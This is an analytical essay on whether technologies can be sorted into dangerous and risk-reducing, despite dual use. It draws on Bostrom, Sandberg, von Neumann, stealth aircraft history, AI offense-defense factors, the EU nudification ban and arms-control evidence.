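# The dual-use objection to sorting technologies into dangerous and risk-reducing

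## What it means to sort technologies by risk

Differential technology development is a strategy in which funders, laboratories and governments try to make technologies that reduce risk arrive before, or faster than, those that increase it. This requires a judgment about each project. A foundation deciding whether to fund a new way of altering viruses, or a laboratory deciding whether to publish or release software that finds security flaws, must judge whether the project will reduce risk. The dual-use objection is a doubt about whether anyone can make that judgment. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) observed that funders increasingly choose work on this basis, and worried that with poor definitions they could create more problems than they solve.

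### Bostrom's definition and his "neutral" class

The practice is much older than the name. Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development* traces it to the Mohists, thinkers in China's Warring States era who developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare, hoping to make aggression impractical. The name comes from *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 survey of threats to humanity's survival, which defines differential technological development as an effort to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and to speed up that of "beneficial" ones, above all any that make other technologies less dangerous.

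Bostrom arrived at this idea by considering the weakness of bans. If a technology has large commercial potential and needs neither rare materials nor big factories, some country or company will probably build it whatever the rules are. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but if the ban is on machines that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could kill everyone. Governments and funders can still influence how fast each technology arrives, and perhaps which arrives first. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014), as excerpted in the compilation *Differential technological development*, allows that bans may be futile in a strong sense, with people eventually obtaining every important capability that technology can give as long as research continues. Even then, it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances.

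Bostrom uses biotechnology as an example. He says societies should promote research into vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics. They should delay the development and spread of biological warfare agents, and the means of carrying them, for as long as possible. With nanotechnology, he wants defenses in place before many independent powers can attack, because once many parties have a technology, it is extremely hard to stop it from spreading further.

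Gas masks and weaponized pathogens are easy to classify. But *Existential Risks* also has a third class, which people who summarize the idea as "defense before offense" tend to leave out. Developments that advance offense and defense equally are "neutral" from a security perspective, unless they are made by countries "we identify as responsible". Bostrom counted those as an advantage to the extent that they widen the countries' technological lead over potential enemies.

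The neutral class is less useful to a grant-maker than it seems, because it covers only developments that help both sides equally. There is no reason to expect most mixed technologies to be so evenly balanced, and where they aren't, someone still has to estimate which side gains more. The exception also makes the verdict depend on who holds the technology, and on who "we" are, since the same discovery is neutral in one country's laboratory and welcome in another's. Neutrality is also not a reason to refuse a project. Bostrom noted that neutral developments may help against natural hazards and may have benefits unrelated to security.

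In Bostrom's scheme, too, a technology's place depends on which other technologies are coming and how it affects them, not just on its own dangers. His 2002 paper lists superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds, among the technologies "especially worth promoting", although it also treats superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The paper argues that people will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, and that it would be better for it to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. Superintelligence that came first could shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanomachines and adequate defenses against them, whereas nanotechnology that came first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Bostrom also recommended surveillance, as a technology that reduces many risks. One can reject these verdicts and still learn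 from the method.

The 2002 definition refers to the "implementation" of technologies, but in a 2019 restatement, quoted in the same compilation, Bostrom wrote of slowing and speeding their "development". The change matters to research funders because a vaccine in use has a fairly clear effect, while the effect of basic research that might lead to a vaccine, and to several other things, is much less certain.

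### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

"Beneficial" is a vague term for a funder to apply. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) gave it more structure in *Differential technology development*. They started from the example of low-emission energy, where governments reduced the harm from one set of technologies by speeding up another, and asked whether the same approach could work for synthetic biology and AI. Their version of the principle is to use "risk-reducing interactions between technologies" by influencing the technologies' relative timing. They call a technology risk-increasing if it does insidious harm or could cause a catastrophe, and they describe three ways another technology can reduce that risk.

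Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Sandberg, also one of the paper's authors, gives the example of permissive action links, coded locks that began in the 1960s to reduce the risk that someone would misuse a nuclear weapon. But military resentment delayed their installation for years, and commanders may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. Safety technologies reduce risk only if the people who hold the dangerous technology are willing to use them.

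Defensive technologies lower the risk without changing the risky technology. Sandberg's example is the seat belt, though a seat belt is part of the car and could also count as a modification of it. A clearer example from the same chapter is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which protects secrets they would otherwise expose without changing the computers themselves.

Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. In biology, some researchers have proposed vaccines that spread from animal to animal, carried by a transmissible virus, as a cheap way to immunize wild populations. Sandberg points out that a delivery method without a virus could also immunize these animals, and nobody would have to learn how to build a virus that spreads.

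The dual-use objection applies to some risk-reducing technologies more than others. Solar panels and locks on warheads are of no special use to an attacker. The objection is stronger for defensive technologies, because people who design a defense usually have to study the attack, and what they learn may also help an attacker. Sandberg's conditions for the strategy allow for this problem. They include that developers can make the risk-reducing technology itself safe and that evaluators can judge its effects correctly. Sandberg thinks the second condition is less likely to hold for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and often mixed.

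The proposal's name and ambition have both changed. The first version of *Differential technology development* presented it as "a responsible innovation principle". By the end of 2023, Sandbrink and colleagues had revised the subtitle to call it a "consideration", and described it as one way to generate options that policymakers should then weigh more broadly. The journal article, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), replaces the old name with the one in its title but keeps the three types. Its stated aim is to reduce "specific risks across a technology portfolio", which is easier than judging a technology as a whole. For example, a funder can ask whether a new sensor lowers the risk from one class of pathogen without first deciding whether sensors are good overall.

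### Which sense of "dual use" the objection needs

People use "dual use" for at least three different contrasts, and much confusion comes from switching between them. Evans and Commins, in *Defining dual use research* (2017), distinguish civilian from military, good from bad, and offensive from defensive.

In export law, "dual use" refers to technologies with both civilian and military uses. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) credits the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s. But Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, date public concern to the Manhattan Project, which led to both the atomic bomb and nuclear power. A standard example is thiodiglycol, a common solvent that is occasionally used in cosmetics and is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Evans and Commins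 explain that dual use in this sense is about control. A government may value both uses, and it wants to decide who gets the technology.

The use of "dual use" to mean having both good and bad uses became prominent in the life sciences after 2001, when researchers in Australia inadvertently created a mousepox virus that killed every animal it infected. A letter published under the title *Limits of Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018) describes this newer sense as more moral and less strategic than the older one, and shows why neither can replace the other. A poxvirus that always kills could obviously be used for harm, but it makes a poor military weapon because nobody can control it after release. A drug that treats soldiers for post-traumatic stress has a military use that is benign.

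Taken literally, "could serve good or bad purposes" covers almost everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of the kitchen knife, which is a daily necessity and also the weapon in at least half of knife crimes. They suggest limiting the term "dual use" to technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. The philosopher John Forge had earlier argued, in *A note on the definition of "dual use"* (2010), that a classification should depend on whether people actually have the capacity and the will to use a thing for bad ends, and not on the mere possibility. Both limits are useful here, because an objection that also applied to kitchen knives would not help a funder decide what to fund.

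Evans and Commins call the pairing of offensive and defensive uses "little discussed". Their example is Project Clear Vision, in which American researchers set out between 1997 and 2000 to recreate Soviet bomblets for spreading biological agents. The US government maintained that the goal was to protect Americans against an attack with such bomblets, but the work might have violated the treaty that bans biological weapons.

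The objection depends on this pairing of offense and defense, or more exactly of harm and protection. Thiodiglycol shows why the other senses of "dual use" are not enough. It has both civilian and military uses, and both good and bad ones, yet it is easy to sort because its good uses, in cosmetics and microscopy, protect nobody from mustard gas. Restricting the solvent would hurt the industries that use it, but easier access can only increase the risk of chemical attack. Sorting becomes hard when the good use protects against the same kind of harm that the bad use causes. For example, research on a dangerous virus may help one group prepare for a pandemic and another group start one. From here on, "dual use" means the capacity of one technology to serve both harm and protection.

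A developer's intention does not determine whether a technology is dangerous or risk-reducing. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed a gun in 1947 to defend Russia, and armies and militias have since carried it in wars all over the world. Evans and Commins remark that whether it is a defensive weapon in any of those wars depends on whether one is holding it or facing it.

### Capabilities, applications and the objection itself

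Stating the objection exactly requires a distinction between capabilities and applications. A capability is what a technology makes possible, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose. An application is the use of a capability by particular users for a particular purpose in a particular setting. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders better access to AI than attackers have, discusses automated penetration testing, in which an AI system probes a network for weaknesses as an intruder would. Finding the weaknesses is the capability. One application is a hospital's own staff running the system and repairing what it finds, and another is a criminal gang running it against the same hospital to steal patient records.

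The offense-defense balance is the cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of preventing it, for a given attacker, target and aim. Suppose the gang needs $20,000 to break into the hospital's network and the hospital needs $100,000 to keep the gang out. The balance is then one to five. The figures would be different for a foreign intelligence service, or for a gang that wants to shut the hospital down rather than steal its records, so there is no single balance for "cybersecurity" or "biology". A new tool that halves both costs leaves the balance at one to five, which is one way to read what Bostrom meant by advancing offense and defense equally. But some gangs that couldn't afford the attack at $20,000 can afford it at $10,000, so the amount of harm can change even if the balance stays the same.

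The dual-use objection is that attackers and defenders can both use most technologies, so anyone who speeds up a technology for protection also speeds up the harm. If so, nobody can usefully sort technologies into dangerous and risk-reducing, and funders and laboratories cannot act on the advice to delay the dangerous ones and advance the risk-reducing ones.

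## The objection and how far it goes

As a list of premises and a conclusion, the dual-use objection is:

1. Attackers and defenders can both use most technologies that matter for security.
2. Anyone who speeds up or slows down such a technology therefore speeds up or slows down both its harmful and its protective uses.
3. If a decision affects both uses, nobody can say whether it raises or lowers risk.
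4. Differential technology development requires someone to say exactly that.
5. So funders and laboratories cannot apply it to most technologies.

Few people dispute the first premise, though it is easy to overstate. *Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms agreements, treats almost all technology as dual use "to some degree", meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. It also finds that the degree varies a lot from one weapons technology to another. Fewer technologies can be used both to harm and to protect. The third premise is the weak one because it needs a supporting argument, and the simplest one people give is that the harmful and protective effects cancel out.

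### Why having both uses does not make the effects cancel

Suppose software for finding security flaws lets criminals break into ten more hospitals a year, while hospitals that use it prevent fifty break-ins. The total then falls by forty. If the two figures were swapped, break-ins would rise by forty. The effects cancel only if the figures are equal, and the fact that both sides can use the software doesn't show whether they are.

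Bostrom made an early version of this reply in a footnote to *Existential Risks*. He accepted that enhanced intelligence could help evil people pursue their ambitions, that dictators could use surveillance, and that people can crush skulls with hammers. "Unmixed blessings are hard to come by," he wrote, but he still thought intelligence enhancement and surveillance were, on balance, well worth promoting. His logic is sound, but he doesn't explain in the footnote how he weighed the benefits against the harms. Nielsen, by contrast, expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

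*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also accepts that technologies are dual use and sorts them anyway. It recommends widely spreading those that favor defenders, and not spreading those that favor attackers and could cause a catastrophe. It argues that biology often favors attackers, because an engineered pathogen copies itself while researchers are still working on a cure. Whether that judgment is right depends on evidence about pathogens and cures, and can't be settled by pointing out that biology is dual use.

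A defender of the objection therefore needs a better reason for the third premise. Perhaps nobody can keep the harmful uses apart from the protective ones for long, or foresee which will matter more, or get others to agree on the answer.

### Inseparability

In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), John von Neumann, a mathematician and member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued that useful and harmful technologies are too close together to separate. One of his main examples was climate control. He expected people to be able to melt ice fields by spreading thin layers of colored matter over them, for roughly the cost of building a railway system. Anyone who could improve one region's climate this way could presumably ruin another's. He wrote that even the most constructive schemes would rest on techniques that also lend themselves to "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined".

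He therefore called suppressing particular technologies a "pseudosolution". He thought the sciences were so intertwined that in the long run only stopping all technological progress would be enough, and that harmful techniques were so close to useful ones that nobody could "separate the lions from the lambs". His evidence was military secrecy, which in his experience kept classified science apart from open science for perhaps five years. He guessed that a separation of useful from harmful subjects would break down within ten. Countries would also gain an advantage by breaking a ban, so some authority would have to enforce it worldwide, and he thought such an authority could exist only if the world had already resolved its international problems.

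But Sandbrink and colleagues define differential technology development in terms of relative timing, so a protective technology only has to arrive early enough, and the separation doesn't have to be permanent. Sandberg imagines a history in which people invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages. Ships would still have crossed the Atlantic, but he thinks vaccines would have prevented the massive pandemics that followed in the Americas.

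Von Neumann anticipated something like this reply. He allowed that a gain of a few years may be important in military secrecy, but wrote that in this case successful separation "would have to be enduring". He didn't explain why, though other passages suggest a reason. He believed that offensive weapons had outrun any plausible defense, and that even a minor invention in nuclear weapons could be decisive before the other side found a countermeasure. In *Defense in Atomic War*, he warned that having a counter to each of an enemy's fifty possible tricks would not be enough unless one could use it almost the instant the trick occurred. If no defense is coming, a ten-year delay only postpones the danger.

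His answer therefore works only where there is no defense to build. Suppose attackers could be ready in three years and defenders need eight. The deployment lag, the time between attackers being able to use a technology and defenders having protection in place, is then five years. If a government can delay the attackers by five years, the lag disappears, and it matters little that the separation then breaks down. A two-year delay still cuts the exposure from five years to three.

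*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on faster defensive technology to contain dangerous AI, because the defenses would have to work in every relevant domain, including against all weapons of mass destruction. This is a good argument against a government relying on defense alone, but a weaker one against funding a particular defense. The paper also acknowledges that the approach may avoid some risks.

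Half a decade is also too short for some technologies. In 1974, the United States began a program to build stealth aircraft, which are designed to be nearly invisible to radar. According to the historian Peter Westwick (2021), in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, the Soviets knew about the program by 1975 from reading trade magazines such as *Aviation Week*. But DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, dates Russia's first flight of a stealth combat aircraft to 2010 and China's to 2011, about three decades after the American F-117 first flew. The American lead lasted that long partly because the planes were so hard to manufacture. Kelly Johnson, who founded Lockheed's secret aircraft division, said of an earlier plane that the Soviets couldn't have copied it even from the blueprints, because they couldn't cut, shape and weld titanium.

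Software is harder to restrict. The US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, and Sandberg attributes its failure largely to how easily people can move algorithms and code. He finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or when few people want it. Stealth had no commercial uses, so it may have been unusually easy to hold back. A funder should expect a much shorter gap for a technology that fits in a computer file and that many companies want.

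Von Neumann rejected the hope of finding "automatically safe channels" for progress, and his remedy was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Nobody can make correct decisions about technology without some idea of which technologies reduce the danger. So although people can quote his essay against permanent lists of good and bad technologies, his advice requires the kind of judgment that, according to the objection, is impossible.

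### Unpredictability

In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defense Ministry's main radar institute, developed a theory of how edges scatter radar waves. As Sandberg tells it, Ufimtsev heard that the work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors saw no reason to block its publication. A US Air Force program then translated it. Engineers at the aircraft company Northrop used it to work out how to shape a plane so that radar waves scatter away from the receiver, and the Air Force gave Lockheed, a competitor, access to Northrop's research. Iraq's radar-based defenses could not detect Lockheed's F-117s when they bombed Baghdad in January 1991. Since Soviet military censors failed to foresee this use, a foundation reading a grant proposal in theoretical physics seems unlikely to foresee such uses either.

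Collier (2026), in *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth*, adds that Ufimtsev and his institute did try applying the theory to airplanes, but the Soviet military still wasn't interested. So the failure was partly one of attention, since people inside the system had seen at least some of the possibilities. But they would also have needed to foresee other advances. Westwick explains that stealth depended on computers powerful enough to calculate how a whole aircraft scatters radar, and on computerized flight controls, because stealthy shapes were often unstable in the air.

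The strategic effects were even harder to predict. Soviet theorists understood them before American analysts did, and the Americans learned partly by studying the Soviet reaction. Some analysts then argued that stealth and precise conventional weapons could make nuclear weapons obsolete, though nuclear doctrine was too entrenched to change. The censors clearly made a mistake from the Soviet point of view, but it is still hard to say whether they made the world more dangerous.

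Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth promoting, which included superintelligence as a help against nanotechnology, also depended on forecasts. Nielsen observes that around 2002 more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about superintelligence, and that by 2024 this had reversed. He wonders how far such classifications depend on which danger comes to mind most easily. He also points out that a superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers with nanotechnology more than it helped defenders. None of this proves Bostrom wrong, but a funder who acted on the list would have been betting on how two technologies that didn't yet exist would interact.

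Sandberg accepts that people often can't tell in advance whether a technology will do more good or harm, but he thinks they sometimes can. He suggests that it's easier when the risk comes from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than conventional ones long before anyone built them, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Research that makes a potential pandemic virus more transmissible also has an obvious risk of accident and misuse. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves steadily. The falling cost of DNA sequencing, for example, makes it possible to predict that people will hardly be able to keep their genomes private. And if a technology spreads slowly, as cars did, people can see what harm it does and develop safety measures.

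Ufimtsev's theory fit these conditions poorly. A theory of wave scattering has no dangerous defining feature. The stealth program sought a tenfold cut in the distance at which Soviet radar could detect a plane, rather than an incremental improvement. A plane's radar cross-section, which measures how large it appears to radar, varies as the fourth power of that distance, so the designers had to reduce it by a factor of 10,000. The program was also secret, which made its effects hard for outsiders to observe. The case shows that the dangers of basic theory can be hard to foresee, but it's weak evidence that nobody can foresee the danger of an enhanced virus.

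Even where the conditions hold, they help more in judging what a technology can do than in judging how people will respond to it. The danger of a machine gun, for example, lies in its defining feature, and its inventor, Hiram Maxim, knew what the gun could do. But he was wrong about what governments would do once they had it. When someone asked him whether the gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible.

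People can also foresee the direction of an effect and get its size badly wrong. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American test of a thermonuclear bomb in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had believed inert contributed to the explosion. The unexpected fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. The bomb could be classified as dangerous without the right figure, but anyone weighing a technology's harms against its benefits needs to know the size of both.

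Sandberg concedes that general-purpose technologies are especially hard to evaluate, which is a large concession because AI is one. Yet one of his examples of a foreseeable harm is that large language models would enable new kinds of scams and disinformation as they improved. It may be possible to predict a particular effect of such a technology even when nobody can predict its overall effect.

### Contested classification

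Nielsen reports that well-informed people have told him brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a machine, are "obviously" defensive, and that others have said they are "obviously" offensive. Some hope the devices will help humans keep up with superintelligent AI, while others fear that companies or governments will use them to influence or dominate people. He finds similar ambiguity in missile shields and forces for nuclear retaliation.

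Even vaccines are on his list, although he thinks they clearly reduce risk overall. A government could deny a vaccine to a group it wanted to harm, or develop one as part of a biological warfare program. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate, is another example. In 2019 Bostrom advised against developing forms of it that would let a single person drastically alter the climate. Others count it as a defense against climate change, but the climate scientist Alan Robock has warned that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon and threaten the food supply of much of the world's population.

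These disputes have different causes, and some are easier to resolve than others. Someone who wants governments to cool the planet by agreement may not disagree with Bostrom, who warned about methods that one person could use alone. Most of the disagreement about vaccines should disappear once people know who is making the vaccine and who will receive it. The dispute over brain-computer interfaces is harder to resolve because much depends on choices that nobody has made yet, such as who will own the devices and how secure they will be. A funder can't discover the right classification of these devices, but may be able to influence it by attaching conditions to its money.

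Other disputes are about values, so more information about the technology won't settle them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, still favors developing superintelligence, but now mainly because it could cure disease and aging. He counts only the interests of people already alive. In his simplest model, they have 40 years left to live on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence succeeds. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone immediately, launching it increases their life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. His fuller models often recommend moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Someone who also cares about future generations could accept these figures and still refuse a 10% risk of extinction. Bostrom acknowledges that on such a view even very long delays can be worthwhile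 if they make extinction less likely, and leaves the analysis for later work.

Nielsen doubts that differential technology development is well enough defined to be a useful category. He grants that it's often reasonably clear whether existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety, reduce risk. But the term is meant to guide investment in new technologies with broad, long-run effects, and he finds it very complicated to judge whether those reduce risk. He reaches no firm conclusion and plans to look for better categories. In the meantime, he advises people to reassess each line of work regularly and to seek independent evaluations from diverse sources.

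The objection is reasonable, but a category can be useful without a sharp boundary. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) accepts that weapons are difficult to divide cleanly into offensive and defensive, because so much depends on how people use them, but still finds the terms helpful as rough guides. A weapon fixed in one place is often there to defend it, while offensive systems generally need to move. A regulator can use that difference without first defining "defensive".

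Nielsen's remedies work better for decisions that can be reversed. A foundation that pays a grant in yearly installments can stop when its reviewers change their minds, but a laboratory can't take back a method it has published. Independent evaluation also has a weakness when any one evaluator can act alone. Suppose ten funders separately consider a project that would increase risk, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Sandberg discusses this problem as the "unilateralist curse", and notes that the same effect helps protective projects, which can go ahead even if most funders wrongly reject them. With a risky project, the evaluators need to compare their judgments before any of them acts.

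In *Which Future?* Nielsen goes further and argues that "a deep enough understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use". Researchers who design viruses to deliver gene therapy want to control how a virus spreads and evades the immune system. People who learn to control such properties for good can very often use the same control to do harm. The Arc Institute tried to limit this danger when it trained its AI model Evo 2 on about 128,000 genomes, leaving out all viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. The model is very poor at generating viruses that infect humans, but Nielsen thinks that further training would easily undo the precaution, and that developers of gene therapies have an economic reason to do that training. Quantum mechanics is an older example of dual use. It led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, and it also underpinned nuclear weapons.

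This is von Neumann's argument again, applied to knowledge instead of techniques, and it doesn't establish the third premise either. In a footnote, Nielsen calls part of his reasoning "only a heuristic" and says that whether deeper understanding does more good than harm is an empirical question. He still wants people to make the world outside the laboratory safer, as they have done with fire. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including on better materials, fire detection systems, and compliance with fire codes, rather than trying to invent a safe match. A smoke detector is much easier to classify than the chemistry of combustion, so sorting should become more reliable as a project moves from general understanding toward a particular product.

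### What each version would rule out

If the harmful and protective effects of dual-use technologies always canceled each other out, a funder could never cite security as a reason to support or refuse such a technology. It would have to choose on other grounds, such as medical or commercial value.

If von Neumann was right about inseparability, a government couldn't rely on a ban or secrecy to remove a danger permanently, and a foundation couldn't fund the protective side of a field and assume that the harmful side wouldn't advance. Both could still try to gain time for a defense. Where no defense is in prospect, they would have to say that they were only postponing the danger.

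If the effects of a technology were unpredictable, that would be no more an argument for openness than for restriction. A funder couldn't reject basic research because of the harm it might eventually lead to, but a laboratory couldn't publish the research on the ground that it was harmless, either, since that is also a forecast, and the one the Soviet censors got wrong.

If classification were always open to reasonable dispute, nobody could give a technology a permanent label, and a laboratory couldn't justify an irreversible release on its own judgment alone. It could still take reversible steps, such as running a one-year project or giving a few outside users access to a system it can switch off.

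## Deciding whether to judge the capability or its applications

The dual-use objection is about "technologies", a word that covers both a theory of radar waves and a particular airplane. Someone deciding about a project can judge it at any of four levels, and the verdict often changes from one level to the next. From most general to most specific, the levels are the body of knowledge the project adds to, the capability it creates, the product people build with that capability, and the use particular people make of the product.

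### One capability at four levels

In AI pattern recognition, software learns the regularities in a set of data and detects what doesn't fit. It relies on machine learning, the study of how computers learn from examples. The same methods are used in spam filters, software that reads medical scans, and weapons that find their own targets. A funder who asks whether machine learning as a whole reduces risk won't get a usable answer, because the field has too many effects to add up.

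Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, give pattern recognition as an example of dual use. Defenders can use it to detect unusual activity on a network, and attackers can use it to develop attacks that escape detection. A funder judging the capability itself would at least have a definite question to answer, since they would have to estimate which side gains more.

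Products are easier to sort than capabilities. An intrusion detector that warns a hospital's staff when something looks wrong on their network seems protective. Malicious software that has learned to imitate normal traffic seems harmful, although it relies on the same capability.

But the way the product is used can reverse the judgment about whether it is dangerous. The hospital's staff make a break-in less likely by running the detector on their own network. A gang could buy the same detector and keep altering its malware until the detector no longer raised an alarm.

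### The case for judging applications

The dual-use objection gets weaker as the thing being judged gets more specific. It is very strong against classifying machine learning as a whole, but has almost no force against calling a hospital's monitoring of its own network risk-reducing, because that monitoring doesn't help attackers. If funders and laboratories could always judge uses, they could mostly ignore the objection.

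Corsi and his coauthors give a reason to judge AI by its uses. They argue that advanced AI systems are, with some exceptions, neutral between offense and defense, and that a system's effect depends on how people develop, deploy and control it. One system can also favor offense in one domain and defense in another. For example, a language model might help banks more than it helps fraudsters, and help propagandists more than it helps the people who try to expose them. A single verdict on that model would hide this difference, even though its developer could act on each use separately.

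Corsi and colleagues use "neutral" to mean that nothing in the technology itself determines whether it serves harm or protection. In Bostrom's scheme, a neutral development is one that helps both sides equally. Corsi and colleagues think that harmful applications of AI are often easier to build than protective ones, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than defending everything.

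They list six factors that do influence it:

1. Raw capability: how many kinds of task the system can do, and how well it does them.
2. Access and control: who can use the system as it stands, and in what ways.
3. Adaptability: how easily people can modify the system or move what it has learned to new tasks.
4. Release and spread: how developers distribute the system, and how easily others can build it into their own products.
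5. Safeguards: refusals, filters, monitoring and audits.
6. Social and political context: the strength of regulation, for example, or tension between countries.

Only the first factor is about what the system can do as built. A developer can change several of the others without making the system less capable, for instance by checking who the customers are. Corsi and colleagues describe access as a possible bottleneck. Tight control limits what anyone, including defenders, can do with a system, however powerful it is.

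The list is useful as a set of reminders, but it has no weights for combining the factors into an overall judgment, and Corsi and colleagues leave measurement to later work. When they apply it to AI-generated disinformation, they describe how several of the factors could help both those who produce it and those who try to detect it, but don't work out who gains more. They also chose not to catalog particular applications because these change too quickly, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to judge a system by a list of its expected uses.

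### Rules that ban a use

Governments have often regulated the uses of a technology rather than the technology itself. The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977, which deals with the climate warfare that von Neumann feared, prohibits military or other hostile uses whose effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. It doesn't try to separate useful techniques from harmful ones. But the convention is weak evidence that such rules work, because governments have had little to gain by breaking it. Sandberg notes that cloud seeding, which the convention's drafters knew from the Vietnam War, was limited and unreliable, and that weather modification still has no real military value.

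The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a better test because lasers work. It bans the use of laser weapons meant to blind people, but doesn't affect the surgeons, surveyors and manufacturers who use lasers every day. The International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed it as the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that governments had prohibited a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle. The protocol came into force in 1998, and Sandberg finds that countries have largely supported it and shown little interest in such weapons. Some countries have developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors, which may partly get around the ban.

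The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" began to apply on December 2, 2026. It covers systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets different tests for deploying a system and for putting one on the market. Whoever deploys a system breaks the ban only by using it to make such material. A company that puts a system on the market breaks the ban if the system is intended to make such material. It also breaks the ban if the system lacks adequate safeguards and people could foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes.

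The law judges deployers by how they use a technology, and sellers partly by the capability they provide. This makes sense, since the seller of a general image generator can't supervise every customer but can decide which requests the product blocks.

### Why uses are hard to control

Violators of the EU ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Yet NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites on the day the ban took effect. The leading sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU. The only one that seemed to have gone offline was governed by the law of Estonia, an EU member.

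One day is too short to judge the EU's ban on AI nudifiers, but there are reasons to expect continued trouble. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, found that most of the harm from sexual deepfakes comes from small sites, often outside the EU. People who run these sites from abroad may ignore the law. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, adds that nobody can verify the big sites' safeguards, although a seller's liability can depend on them.

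A capability remains available even after a site offering it closes. The Next Web describes an audit by the group AI Forensics of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and run them in small apps called Spaces. Only 3% of the audited Spaces moderated their own output. The group's lead researcher said that most of the Spaces it tested could produce nonconsensual intimate images, and that people were using them to do so despite Hugging Face's rules. If regulators remove one app, someone else can build another around the same model. Shultz and colleagues therefore want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

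Corsi and colleagues give an earlier example of how release and spread can lead to misuse. The developers of GPT-J, a language model, released it openly, and it was small enough for others to deploy easily. Its availability helped someone create WormGPT, a model for cybercriminals. An evaluator who judged GPT-J only by its developers' intended uses would have missed this misuse.

A product that would reduce risk if everyone followed the rules can increase it if a few people break them. Suppose a company sells a network-monitoring tool to 1,000 customers under a license that forbids attacks, and each customer who obeys the license prevents 0.1 break-ins a year. If the company assumes that everyone obeys, it will expect the tool to prevent 100 break-ins a year. But if 50 of the customers are criminals who each use it to carry out three extra break-ins a year, they cause 150 while the other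 950 customers prevent 95, so the tool adds 55 break-ins a year.

### Evidence from arms control

Some uses are much easier to police than others. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe studied why in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which covers 24 technologies that countries have used to arm themselves in modern times. They split five of these by period because the technology had changed, giving 29 episodes. They use "dual use" in its older sense, meaning both civilian and military, but their two measures are also helpful for thinking about harm and protection.

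The first measure, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on whether the two differ in appearance, development and deployment, and on how fast one can be converted into the other. If the uses are hard to distinguish, countries must inspect more closely to catch cheating.

The second measure, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It determines how much an inspection would reveal. Inspectors in a nuclear plant learn little about the rest of a country's army, but inspectors in a drone factory might learn about many other weapons and products.

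| Can outsiders tell the uses apart? | Is the technology widely used? | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970 |
| Yes | Yes, in at least one realm | 16 | 16 | Warships, lasers |
| No | Mostly not | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology |
| No | Yes, in at least one realm | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons, armed drones after 2006 |

Countries reached some agreement in all 18 episodes where outsiders could tell the uses apart, though in three of these the winners of a war imposed the agreement on the losers. Countries reached an agreement in only four of the other 11 episodes. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the last row a "dead zone". The only agreement in that row, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no system for checking compliance.

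The same technology can also become easier or harder to control. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space missions and nuclear missiles. The United States wanted inspections as part of a proposed missile freeze, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos, while larger space rockets flew from well-known launch centers. American officials could tell missiles from space rockets at a distance, so they stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles.

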